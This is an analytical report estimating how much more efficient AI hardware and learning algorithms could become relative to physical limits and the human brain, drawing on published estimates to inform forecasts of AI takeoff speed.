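- **N**, the number of transistors that switch in each operation, is 30 to 3,000. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and in practice about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each step. The high end allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. Each switch also charges one wire, so N appears in both terms.
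- **C**, the capacitance of a meter of wire, is 2e-11 to 2e-10 farads. It determines how much charge a wire needs to reach a given voltage. Today's chips are at the high end and have not improved on this measure since 2007.
- **L**, the average length of a wire, is 12.5 to 190 nanometers, compared with about 240 today.
- **V**, the voltage, is 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5e-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from across the ranges and got an average limit of 4.7e15 operations per joule.

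Ho and colleagues converted the 4-bit limit to 16 bits to compare it with the H100. Multiplying two numbers with the ordinary school method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of their length, so a 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9e14 per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

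In the model, the energy that the wires use is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would reduce it by a factor of 36. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but the authors thought that correcting the resulting errors would cancel out the savings. The model therefore excludes the millivolt switches that Byrnes hopes for. It also excludes chips that recover the energy of their signals.

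The model also assumes that a typical wire is as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. Fetching data from further away uses far more energy. In current hardware, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5e-12 joules, over 30 times as much as the 16-bit arithmetic. A real chip could get close to the limit only if it used each number many times after fetching it.

Chips have closed little of the gap since 2023. At 16 bits, the TPU v7 performs about 2.3e12 operations per joule, which is still a factor of about 130 below the limit. Moving to 4-bit formats made chips faster, but the gap at 4 bits is wider, about 350-fold for Maia 200 and 440-fold for Blackwell Ultra. By the reasoning of Ho and colleagues, halving the number of bits should cut the energy per multiplication to a quarter, but real chips get only about half of that benefit, presumably because they use so much energy on control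 and moving data.

A 200-fold improvement is between 7 and 8 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2 to 2.7 years, it would take 15 to 21 years.

### Cannell's estimate for the chips of 2021

Cannell was more pessimistic about conventional chips, estimating in *Brain Efficiency* that the GPUs of 2021 were only 1 to 2 OOMs from their practical limit. He calculated that such a chip would need about 1 watt if each switch used a single electron at 1 volt, while real ones used about 100 watts, a gap of 2 OOMs. Each transistor might also need ten or so segments of wire, each using as much energy as the switch, which would reduce the room for improvement to about 1 OOM. He expected less than that in practice.

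Later chips have stayed within Cannell's limit. According to Epoch AI's figures, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, an improvement of half an OOM. The best 4-bit chips have improved by more, but Cannell's limit was for a device "doing all the same logic", and multiplying 4-bit numbers takes simpler logic. If efficiency at fixed precision keeps doubling at the recent pace, it will reach ten times the 2021 level between about 2028 and 2030. Any progress beyond that would rule out the lower end of his estimate.

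The upper end is closer to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose average would put the GPUs of 2021 somewhat more than 2.3 OOMs from the limit. Part of the difference arises because Cannell assumed that about half of a GPU's transistors switch in each cycle, whereas Ho and colleagues assumed a tenth. If only a tenth switch, each switch must use five times as much energy as Cannell calculated, which raises his estimate of the room for improvement from 2 OOMs to 2.7. He was probably too pessimistic, but both estimates imply that conventional chips will reach their limit long before they become a million times more efficient.

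### From erasures to operations

Forethought arrives at a much larger number by asking what physics allows any irreversible computer to do, whatever it is made of. The calculation has four steps:

1. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3e-21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3e20 erasures.
2. An 8-bit operation that doesn't save its inputs erases at least 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for the steps in between and rounds the total to 10 erasures.
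3. Dividing 3e20 by 10 gives a limit of 3e19 operations per joule.
4. Today's chips perform about 1e13, so they could become 3 million times more efficient, or 6.5 OOMs.

The second step is the least certain. An ordinary multiplier combines bits in hundreds of small steps, most of which discard information. To lose only 10 bits, it would have to save or undo nearly all of its intermediate results, which is close to reversible computing. Hänninen and colleagues estimate that efficient digital multipliers make 512 erasures when multiplying 8-bit numbers. The table shows how this changes the result.

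| Erasures per operation | Maximum operations per joule | Improvement over 1e13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3e19 | 6.5 OOMs |
| 100 | 3e18 | 5.5 OOMs |
| 512 | 6e17 | 4.8 OOMs |
| 1,000 | 3e17 | 4.5 OOMs |

Every row assumes that erasing a bit takes no more energy than Landauer's bound. If each erasure takes 1 electronvolt, as Cannell thinks a fast and reliable switch requires, the 512 erasures in one operation use 8e-17 joules. The limit is then 1.2e16 operations per joule, only 3.1 OOMs above today's chips. Counting the energy used by wires and control circuits brings that gap close to the 2 to 2.5 OOMs that Ho and colleagues found.

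A reasonable estimate is that conventional chips can become 2 to 3 OOMs more efficient. Forethought expects only about 2 OOMs from the current technology, and the other 4 OOMs in its estimate depend on engineers replacing that technology.

### Hardware that could go further

Reversible computers would recover the energy of their signals instead of turning it into heat. When a chip charges a wire suddenly, it loses about as much energy as it stores. If it raises the voltage gradually, it loses less, and taking ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth. The chip can then recover most of the stored energy and reuse it. The energy lost per operation has no fixed minimum, which is why Forethought thinks reversible computing could exceed its limit of 6.5 OOMs.

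The slower speed is expensive, however. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023, would use $3,000 of electricity in five years. Suppose a reversible chip had the same price, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. To match the H100's output, its owner would have to spend $270,000 on nine more chips and would save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible chips would therefore have to be very cheap, or electricity very scarce, before developers had a reason to switch. Engineers would also have to redesign the circuits so that signals arrive at the right moment.

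Vaire Computing, a startup that employs Michael Frank, tested a chip in 2025 that recovered part of the energy in a small circuit. The company hopes to make chips 4,000 times more efficient than conventional ones, but expects this to take 10 to 15 years. Because the test covered only a small circuit, it didn't show how much energy the controls of a complete processor would use, a problem Frank raised in the debate over Cannell's essay.

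Wires in superconducting chips would have no resistance, but most designs must be kept at about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. A superconducting chip must therefore lose less than a 75th as much energy as an ordinary one to save any energy overall, and real refrigerators need several times more energy than a perfect one.

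Light can carry data over long distances with very little loss. But its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a chip, so optical parts are too large to replace the short wires between transistors, as Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency*. Google already uses optical switches to connect its chips, but the chips still do arithmetic electronically.

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips save most of the energy that other chips use to fetch data. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, stores a whole neural network next to its arithmetic units. It classified images using about a 25th of the energy of a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. That network fit on one chip, but a leading language model would need a great many. Some designs also do the arithmetic with analog signals. The best results Cannell found for these were at less than 4 bits of precision.

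NorthPole's approach is the nearest to practical use, because factories can already make such chips. But it mainly helps chips get closer to the CMOS limit. Only reversible or superconducting computers could go far beyond that limit, and both are much less developed.

### How long a new generation takes

Nvidia now releases a new AI chip every year, according to Data Center Dynamics, but each one takes longer than a year to develop. Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, writes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software and that designers must predict what customers will want when a chip reaches the market. Google began planning several years ahead for the demand that its 2026 chips serve.

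A new chip design can spread quickly once it is ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips first appear in Epoch AI's sales data at the end of 2024, and by the second quarter of 2025 they made up about 60% of spending on AI chips. Those sales relied on existing factories and a manufacturing process similar to the one used for the previous generation.

AI could shorten chip design, perhaps by a lot. Davidson and colleagues think factories could start making a new design within weeks, but would take about a year to produce as many chips as the world already has. If a new design requires new manufacturing technology, they expect a delay of many months while factories adopt it, and new factories take years to build. A switch to reversible or superconducting computers would probably need both new manufacturing technology and new factories.

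Suppose an AI designs a chip that is ten times as fast at the same power, and every factory starts making it immediately. If output continues at a rate that would double the stock in a year, the new chips will equal about 40% of the old stock after six months. Total computing power will be about five times its starting level, an increase of 0.7 OOMs. A chip only twice as fast would bring the total to 1.8 times the starting level, compared with 1.4 times with the old design. For comparison, the B200 does less than 50% more 8-bit computation per joule than the H100. Better chips could therefore add several OOMs of computing power during a takeoff that lasts a decade or more, but they would add less than one OOM during a takeoff that lasts six months.

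## How efficient AI is now and how fast it is improving

New chips would add less than one order of magnitude of computing power in six months, so a fast takeoff depends on how inefficiently AI uses existing chips. Training is much less efficient than human learning, since the biggest models use hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as a brain probably performs while growing up. Trained models are harder to judge, because they can answer a short question with less energy than a brain but seem to use far more on a day of research.

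### Training compared with a lifetime of learning

Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known runs of 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 4.1-fold a year in the computation used to train notable models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP. Growth at this rate from GPT-4 gives about 5e26 FLOP for mid-2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4, and about 2e27 for mid-2026.

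The table divides those two figures by the range of lifetime computation that Carlsmith's estimates imply for a brain.

| Brain's computation over 30 years | Grok 4, 2025 (5e26 FLOP) | Trend for mid-2026 (2e27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | 50,000 times the brain | 200,000 times |
| 1e24 FLOP | 500 times | 2,000 times |
| 1e26 FLOP | 5 times | 20 times |

In the middle row, AI is 2.7 to 3.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient than the brain. Forethought's gap of 5 OOMs is for a future run of 1e29 FLOP, which the trend would reach around 2029. If a run of 2e27 FLOP were enough to match top human experts, the gap to the brain would be 3.3 OOMs, and Forethought's midpoint for total headroom would fall from 12 OOMs to about 10.

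The gap in energy is wider. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4e12 16-bit operations per joule at full speed, so 5e26 FLOP would take at least 3.6e14 joules on such chips. A brain uses about 2e10 joules in 30 years, which is 18,000 times less. The true ratio is higher, since chips in a training run also need cooling and spend part of their time waiting for data.

Both comparisons treat a model as equivalent to one person, which is unfair in two ways. First, developers can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Once the copies do the work of more than 18,000 people, their training has used less energy per worker than a human upbringing. Second, the models still fall short of people at many jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test of six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model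 that met this standard might need a larger training run.

### The energy to answer one question

The price of using a trained model gives a rough estimate of how much energy it uses. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Experts get about 70% in their own fields. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could score 75% for $0.0004 per question.

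1. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes for a question. At 20 watts, the brain uses 10 watt-hours.
2. Electricity makes up about 4% of the cost of computing, at the rental price Cannell gave for data-center hardware. That share of $0.0004 is $0.000016.
3. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.000016 buys 0.16 watt-hours.
4. The model therefore uses about a sixtieth as much energy as the brain.

Even if OpenAI spent the whole price on electricity, the model would use 4 watt-hours, less than half of the brain's 10. An expert who needed only five minutes would use 1.7 watt-hours, still ten times the model's estimated use. One reader suggested to Roodman and Bye that OpenAI might heavily subsidize the price, in which case the model could use more energy than estimated. But OpenAI would have to charge only about a sixtieth of its costs for the model to use as much energy as the brain.

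Including the energy used for learning doesn't change the result much. A training run that uses 100 gigawatt-hours adds 0.1 watt-hours to each question when spread over a trillion questions. The energy used in a person's first 30 years, spread over 80,000 hours of work, adds about 35 watt-hours to each half hour.

However, a multiple-choice exam favors AI because much of the work is recalling facts. A calculator also uses less energy than the brain, but only for arithmetic. The same energy calculation gives a very different result for open-ended work.

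### The energy to finish a day's work

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, compares models with skilled people on software and research tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that models usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a task suitable for comparing the energy use of AI and the brain. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with the help of one of two AI models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in eight hours, or 1.6 cents of electricity. If electricity is 4% of an AI system's cost, the system has to finish a comparable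 task for 40 cents to be as efficient as the brain.

Agents that work for hours can cost much more than that. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. If 4% of that again goes to electricity, it buys 9,200 kilowatt-hours, about 57,000 times what the researcher's brain uses in an eight-hour day. Even if the agents did the work of 100 people, they would use nearly 600 times as much energy as 100 brains. These are the heaviest users, and their bills may include a large profit margin, so typical ratios are probably lower. The agents are also unreliable. At OpenAI they finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and they fail at three quarters of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

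### Whether parity used up the slack

On the GPQA exam, AI passed human experts while it clearly still had a lot of room to become more efficient. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 could score 75% at 30 cents a question. By the method above, it used 120 watt-hours per question, 12 times as much as a brain. Over the next 18 months, the cost of the same score fell 725-fold, or 2.9 OOMs, and cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for only part of that fall. Cannell had expected AI to match people only when the technology was close to the brain's efficiency, which would leave little to gain afterwards.

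An earlier case is more extreme. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3-high system on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy. The system did about as well as people do. If a person takes five minutes over a puzzle, their brain uses 1.7 watt-hours. If 4% of the $3,000 went to electricity, the system used 1,200 kilowatt-hours, roughly 700,000 times as much energy.

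New abilities are often expensive to run when they first appear. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most capable models on a test rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting larger and writing out more reasoning before they answer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question. Developers seem willing to accept high running costs for a new capability before they work on making it efficient.

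Cannell's prediction was about general intelligence, and results on a few exams don't refute it. Chips are also much closer to the brain's efficiency than these ratios suggest. If a brain does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 5e13 FLOP per joule, about five times as many as the best chips of 2026. Most of the excess energy must therefore come from software that needs more operations than a brain would, and Cannell's evidence was weakest on software. He had allowed that early human-level AI might use 100 times as much power as a brain. Estimates based on the heavy users' bills are higher than that, but they depend on a guess about how many people the users' agents replace. The training gap is harder for him to explain, unless the brain's lifetime computation is near the top of the range, at 1e26 FLOP. In that case, today's largest training runs use only 5 to 20 times as much computation as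 the brain.

### Inferring progress from a fixed loss

Researchers usually measure improvement in training algorithms by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. For language models, the result is a score called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. A loss of 5.3 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were guessing among 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.4 corresponds to about 80 tokens.

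Suppose an old method needs 1e20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 1e19. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, because each operation achieves as much as ten did with the old method. This gain is the software part of effective compute.

One way to measure the gain in algorithmic efficiency is to collect published results from many models and fit a formula that separates the effect of more computation from the effect of later methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for hundreds of models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling in efficiency roughly every eight months. Physical computation grew by about 7 orders of magnitude in the same period, so algorithms contributed a little over 4 of the roughly 11 orders of magnitude of combined growth.

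The weakness of this method is that training budgets grew while algorithms improved, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. In a later reanalysis, Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

The other way is to train models with and without a particular improvement. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most of them saved less than half of the computation. Together, the changes since 2017 made training less than 10 times more efficient, which agrees with Byrnes's estimate for improvements other than the transformer. Gains from separate improvements overlapped. Multiplying the individual results, including the change to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times more efficient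 than its predecessor.

Published estimates for improvements the group did not test raise the total somewhat. Better training data might contribute a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.7, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 2. The combined gain is still under 100-fold, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000-fold.

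### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing progress seems to come from one invention, the transformer, whose advantage depends on how much computation a developer uses. Before 2017, the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The transformer instead compares all the tokens in a passage with one another directly.

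Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how much computation each needed to reach a given loss. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times more efficient at the harder target of 4.4. The gap grew without any change to either design, because the LSTM gained less from each additional unit of computation.

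Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, gives this breakdown:

| Source of improvement since the LSTM | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| The transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

The second row is the change from the rule OpenAI researchers proposed in 2020, which favored larger networks, to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule. The benefit of this change also grows with scale. On this account, progress averaged 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, and a factor of 6.5 still separates this account from the historical estimate. At small budgets of around 1e16 FLOP, progress over the whole decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would give over ten years.

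The extrapolation is long, and its result is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The study stops in 2023, before models trained to reason at length became common. It cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models brought another 10-fold gain in training compute, but made models much more expensive to run.

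If most gains do depend on scale, the usual estimate that efficiency improves a few-fold a year partly reflects growth in the computation used for training. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

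Because these efficiency gains depend on scale, they would be harder to sustain in a takeoff driven only by software. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest training run could not keep growing fourfold a year, so existing methods would stop pulling further ahead of older ones. But scale-dependence also makes a sudden jump more plausible. If a new design's advantage over the transformer grew with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, developers who already train on 1e27 FLOP would get the new design's full benefit at once. The design might look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers would need large computers to recognize its value.

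### How fast running costs are falling

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of a given level of performance across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In their summary of that work, Roodman and Bye report yearly falls of 7-fold to 10-fold for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach it can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

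These figures are prices, which can fall even if models do no less computation. *The Price of Progress* tries to separate the causes. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then drops every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

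To remove the effect of competition, the group analyzed open-weight models separately. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies sell access to the same one and none can charge much more than the cost of the hardware. The group then divided out the falling price of GPU computation. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, including better data and the training of small models on the answers of larger ones. Hardware and competition together account for the other factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

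If the same proportions apply to the 725-fold price fall on GPQA, better algorithms alone cut the price of reaching the same score by a factor of about 23 to 90 in 18 months. Even the low estimate would mean that software had room to become more than ten times as efficient on a task where AI had already passed human experts.

The estimate of 3-fold a year is uncertain. Its source compares it with an experiment by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held fixed, or only about 1.8-fold a year. The adjustment for hardware may also be too small. Running a language model depends on memory and on connections between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If memory and connections improved that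 much faster than arithmetic in 2024 and 2025 too, some of the apparent progress in algorithms was progress in hardware.

### Why published rates differ so much

The following figures all describe how quickly AI became cheaper, but they hold different things constant.

| Source | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The price per token of the same model | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu | The price per token at the same estimated ability | 1.7-fold |
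| *The Price of Progress* | The cost of a test score, algorithms only | 3-fold |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | The median list price per token, whatever the model's quality | 4-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | The cost of a test score, all causes | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman | The lowest cost of a test score, all causes | 13-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The same, just after a model first reaches the score | 75-fold |

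The first two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combined 21,024 posted prices with test scores for hundreds of models. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows each model separately misses most of the improvement. Zhu's second index adjusts for ability and shows an improvement of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, depending on how the calculation treats errors in the test scores.

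*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which does not adjust for models' ability, reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Price per token can understate progress, because a newer model may be better, or overstate it, because a newer model may use many more tokens to finish the same job. Zhu tried to adjust for this and found no clear fall in the price of a completed task. But the adjustment covered only 14 of the 87 cheapest models in Epoch AI's data and used token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month, so this evidence is too thin to contradict Roodman's result.

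Much of the remaining difference comes from which models each study includes. Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. In *The Price of Progress*, including models that were not the best value for money nearly halves the rate. Difficulty matters even more. In the same study, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

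The tests may be unreliable. Zhu found signs that questions from six widely used tests had leaked into training data. Leaving those tests out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three methods it cut the estimated effect of ability on price by about half. Leaked questions can therefore badly distort estimates of the rate of progress, which depend on the distances between models, even when the ranking is right.

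The most relevant rate for takeoff forecasts is how fast algorithms alone improve efficiency, since chips are fixed over a few months and competition doesn't make AI more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 3.2-fold a year for running trained models, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. A tenfold improvement takes about two years at the central rate, more than five at the slow end and just over one at the fast end. This rate is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

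### Why a rate does not show the distance to a limit

A technology can improve at a steady rate until it is almost at its limit, so fast progress doesn't necessarily mean that a lot of room remains. Suppose that engineers remove 90% of the remaining avoidable cost each year. The table compares two technologies that start at a cost of 1, one whose cost can fall by 3 OOMs and one whose cost can fall by 10.

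| After | Limit 3 OOMs away | Limit 10 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 2 years | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 years | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 4 years | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

After two years, the first technology has used up two thirds of its headroom, but the two technologies' costs differ by only 10%. Estimates of AI prices are far less precise than that, so we could not use them to tell the two cases apart until the third or fourth year.

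A slowdown is also poor evidence. In Zhu's index, ability-adjusted prices did not fall between January and July 2026, but half of the decline since January 2025 had come in just two months, when cheap new models appeared. A six-month pause may mean only that companies released few such models. Progress can also look steady despite diminishing returns to research effort, if developers keep adding researchers and computers to compensate.

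The limit also depends on the task. A machine that had memorized the answers to a fixed exam could reproduce them using almost no energy, so the cost of reaching a given GPQA score could keep falling long after AI had stopped becoming more efficient at new problems. If training algorithms kept improving at the measured rates of 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold a year, they would need about 7 to 10 years to close a 2,000-fold gap with the brain. Whether they could then improve further depends on the software ceiling, which has to be estimated in some other way.

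## How far learning algorithms could improve beyond the brain

Physicists can calculate the least energy needed to erase a bit, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computation needed to learn or think. Forecasters instead estimate the software ceiling, which is the highest efficiency that better algorithms and data could reach on fixed hardware. They list ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each would help. Davidson and Houlden give the most explicit list and estimate that the ceiling is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the brain's efficiency.

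### Why no theorem sets the ceiling

Mathematicians can prove limits on how efficiently some tasks can be done. Suppose a program sorts a million names by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orderings. A million names have about 2^18,500,000 possible orderings, so in the worst case the program needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons, whatever algorithm it uses.

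The proof depends on specifying both the task and the steps the program may take. A program that sorts phone numbers digit by digit never compares two of them, so the limit does not apply to it. General intelligence has no exact definition, and its designers may use any steps a computer can carry out.

The least computation needed to produce an ability also depends on what the designers already have. For example, copying a trained network requires no training. Davidson and Houlden suggest that AI could eventually write knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it, which would make it hard to distinguish a very efficient learner from one that starts with the answers. Many proofs of such minimums also concern the hardest possible inputs, while a mind only has to cope with the real world, which may be much more regular.

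Even for an exactly defined task, the proven minimum number of steps can be far below the number the best known method takes. The permanent of a table of numbers is a sum with one term for each way to pick one entry from every row and column. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that these proven minimums grow more slowly than an exponential, while the best known method needs about 2^n steps for a table with n rows.

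There must be some limit to how much software can improve. Davidson and Houlden point out that no program could give a basic calculator the abilities of a top human expert. A computer with a fixed memory can also hold only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. Neither argument shows how far above the brain that limit is.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first AI that can fully automate AI research will take about 4 orders of magnitude more compute than a human lifetime of learning, with a range of 2 to 6. The uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation would by itself produce that range. They then list seven ways training could become more efficient than human learning.

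| Source of improvement | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| **From the first AI that automates AI research to human learning** | 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold | 2 to 6 |
| More data for each connection | 10-fold to 100,000-fold | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3-fold to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| Higher-quality data | 3-fold to 300-fold | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3-fold to 100-fold | 0.5 to 2 |
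| Combining the best of human variation | 3-fold to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | 3-fold to 30-fold | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3-fold to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| **The seven factors multiplied** | 7,000-fold to 90 trillion-fold | 4 to 14 |
| **The same, reduced for double counting** | 10,000-fold to 10 billion-fold | 4 to 10 |
| **Total headroom** | | 6 to 16 |

The relevance and quality factors concern what people learn from. An expert in machine learning spends at most about eight hours a day on focused study, while a machine could study all day. Much of the expert's education also went on subjects such as poetry and history, although training on poetry may help language models more than this argument assumes. People learn faster from a good teacher with well-organized material, and AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

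Three features of the brain suggest that learning algorithms could improve beyond it. First, signals take time to cross the brain, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, whereas AI training can adjust every connection according to its effect on the final result. Second, people differ widely in ability, so a designer could combine the variations that help. By a rough calculation, a gain of about 30 IQ points is equivalent to doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to about a tenfold increase. Third, evolution leaves some poor designs in place, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending near where it started. The genome also limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 1e9 bits of instructions, and AI could write a much longer one.

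Coordination fits less clearly on the list. Copies of an AI could exchange internal states directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into words. This would make a team of copies more capable, but it would not reduce the computation needed to train each copy.

Davidson and Houlden reduce the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some gains may be counted more than once. For example, a learning rule that uses information from the whole network counts both as an escape from biological limits and as a better learning rule. They do not calculate the overlap, so the figure of 10 is a judgment. They also leave the bottom of the range at 4 OOMs, although correcting for double counting would lower that too.

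More than half of the room for improvement on this list comes from data. The three data factors multiply to between 2 and 8.5 OOMs, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 for the three brain-design factors. AI systems would have to produce this data by building their own practice environments and examples, and they are unlikely to find another source as convenient as the internet. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that the model does not treat data carefully enough and called this one of its biggest weaknesses.

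### Whether the brain is undertrained

The factor for more data per connection has the widest range, accounting for 4 of the 10 OOMs between the lowest and highest products. It relies on DeepMind's Chinchilla rule that a language model uses its training budget best when it learns from about 20 tokens per parameter, or adjustable connection. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and count one data point for each second of a 30-year upbringing. That gives 1e9 data points, or one per 100,000 synapses. To follow the rule, a person would need 2e15 data points, which would take more than 60 million years at one per second.

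If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain with much more experience could learn just as well with far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers who estimated the energy limit for CMOS chips, calculated a reduction of 4.5 OOMs, or about 30,000-fold.

This result is hard to believe if taken literally. Reducing a lifetime's 1e24 FLOP by 4.5 OOMs leaves 3e19 FLOP. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so by the Chinchilla rule the best model for that much compute has about 500 million parameters and is trained on 10 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 was three times that size in 2019, and no model trained with so little compute comes close to matching a person.

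DeepMind fitted the rule to transformers that learn from text, and brains evidently learn much more from each piece of experience. The best balance between size and data should be different for a learner that needs less data, so evolution may have come much closer to the best balance for a brain than the rule suggests. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain could follow a completely different rule, and the low end of their range is only a tenfold gain.

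The saving also depends on what counts as a data point. Cannell's figure for a lifetime's experience is 1e15 bits. If a data point is 16 bits, about the most that a token can carry, that amounts to 6e13 data points instead of 1e9. With that number, DeepMind's fitted formula gives a saving of at most about 1 order of magnitude, down from 4.5.

There is still a good biological reason to expect some gain, because animals die before they can learn for thousands of years, while developers can give a network as much experience as they can collect. But the case for a gain of several orders of magnitude rests on a formula that fails when applied to people. The other six factors alone multiply to a gain of between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

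### More ability or less computation

A thousandfold gain in training efficiency can mean that developers get the same ability from a thousandth of the computation, or that they use as much computation as before and get an ability that would previously have taken a thousand times more. These two measures agree if a new method is better by the same factor at every scale, but they can differ greatly if its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

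The gains beyond the brain that Davidson and Houlden describe are upward ones. They think there could be much less room for downward gains, because a developer who keeps cutting training compute soon reaches amounts that are obviously too small. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

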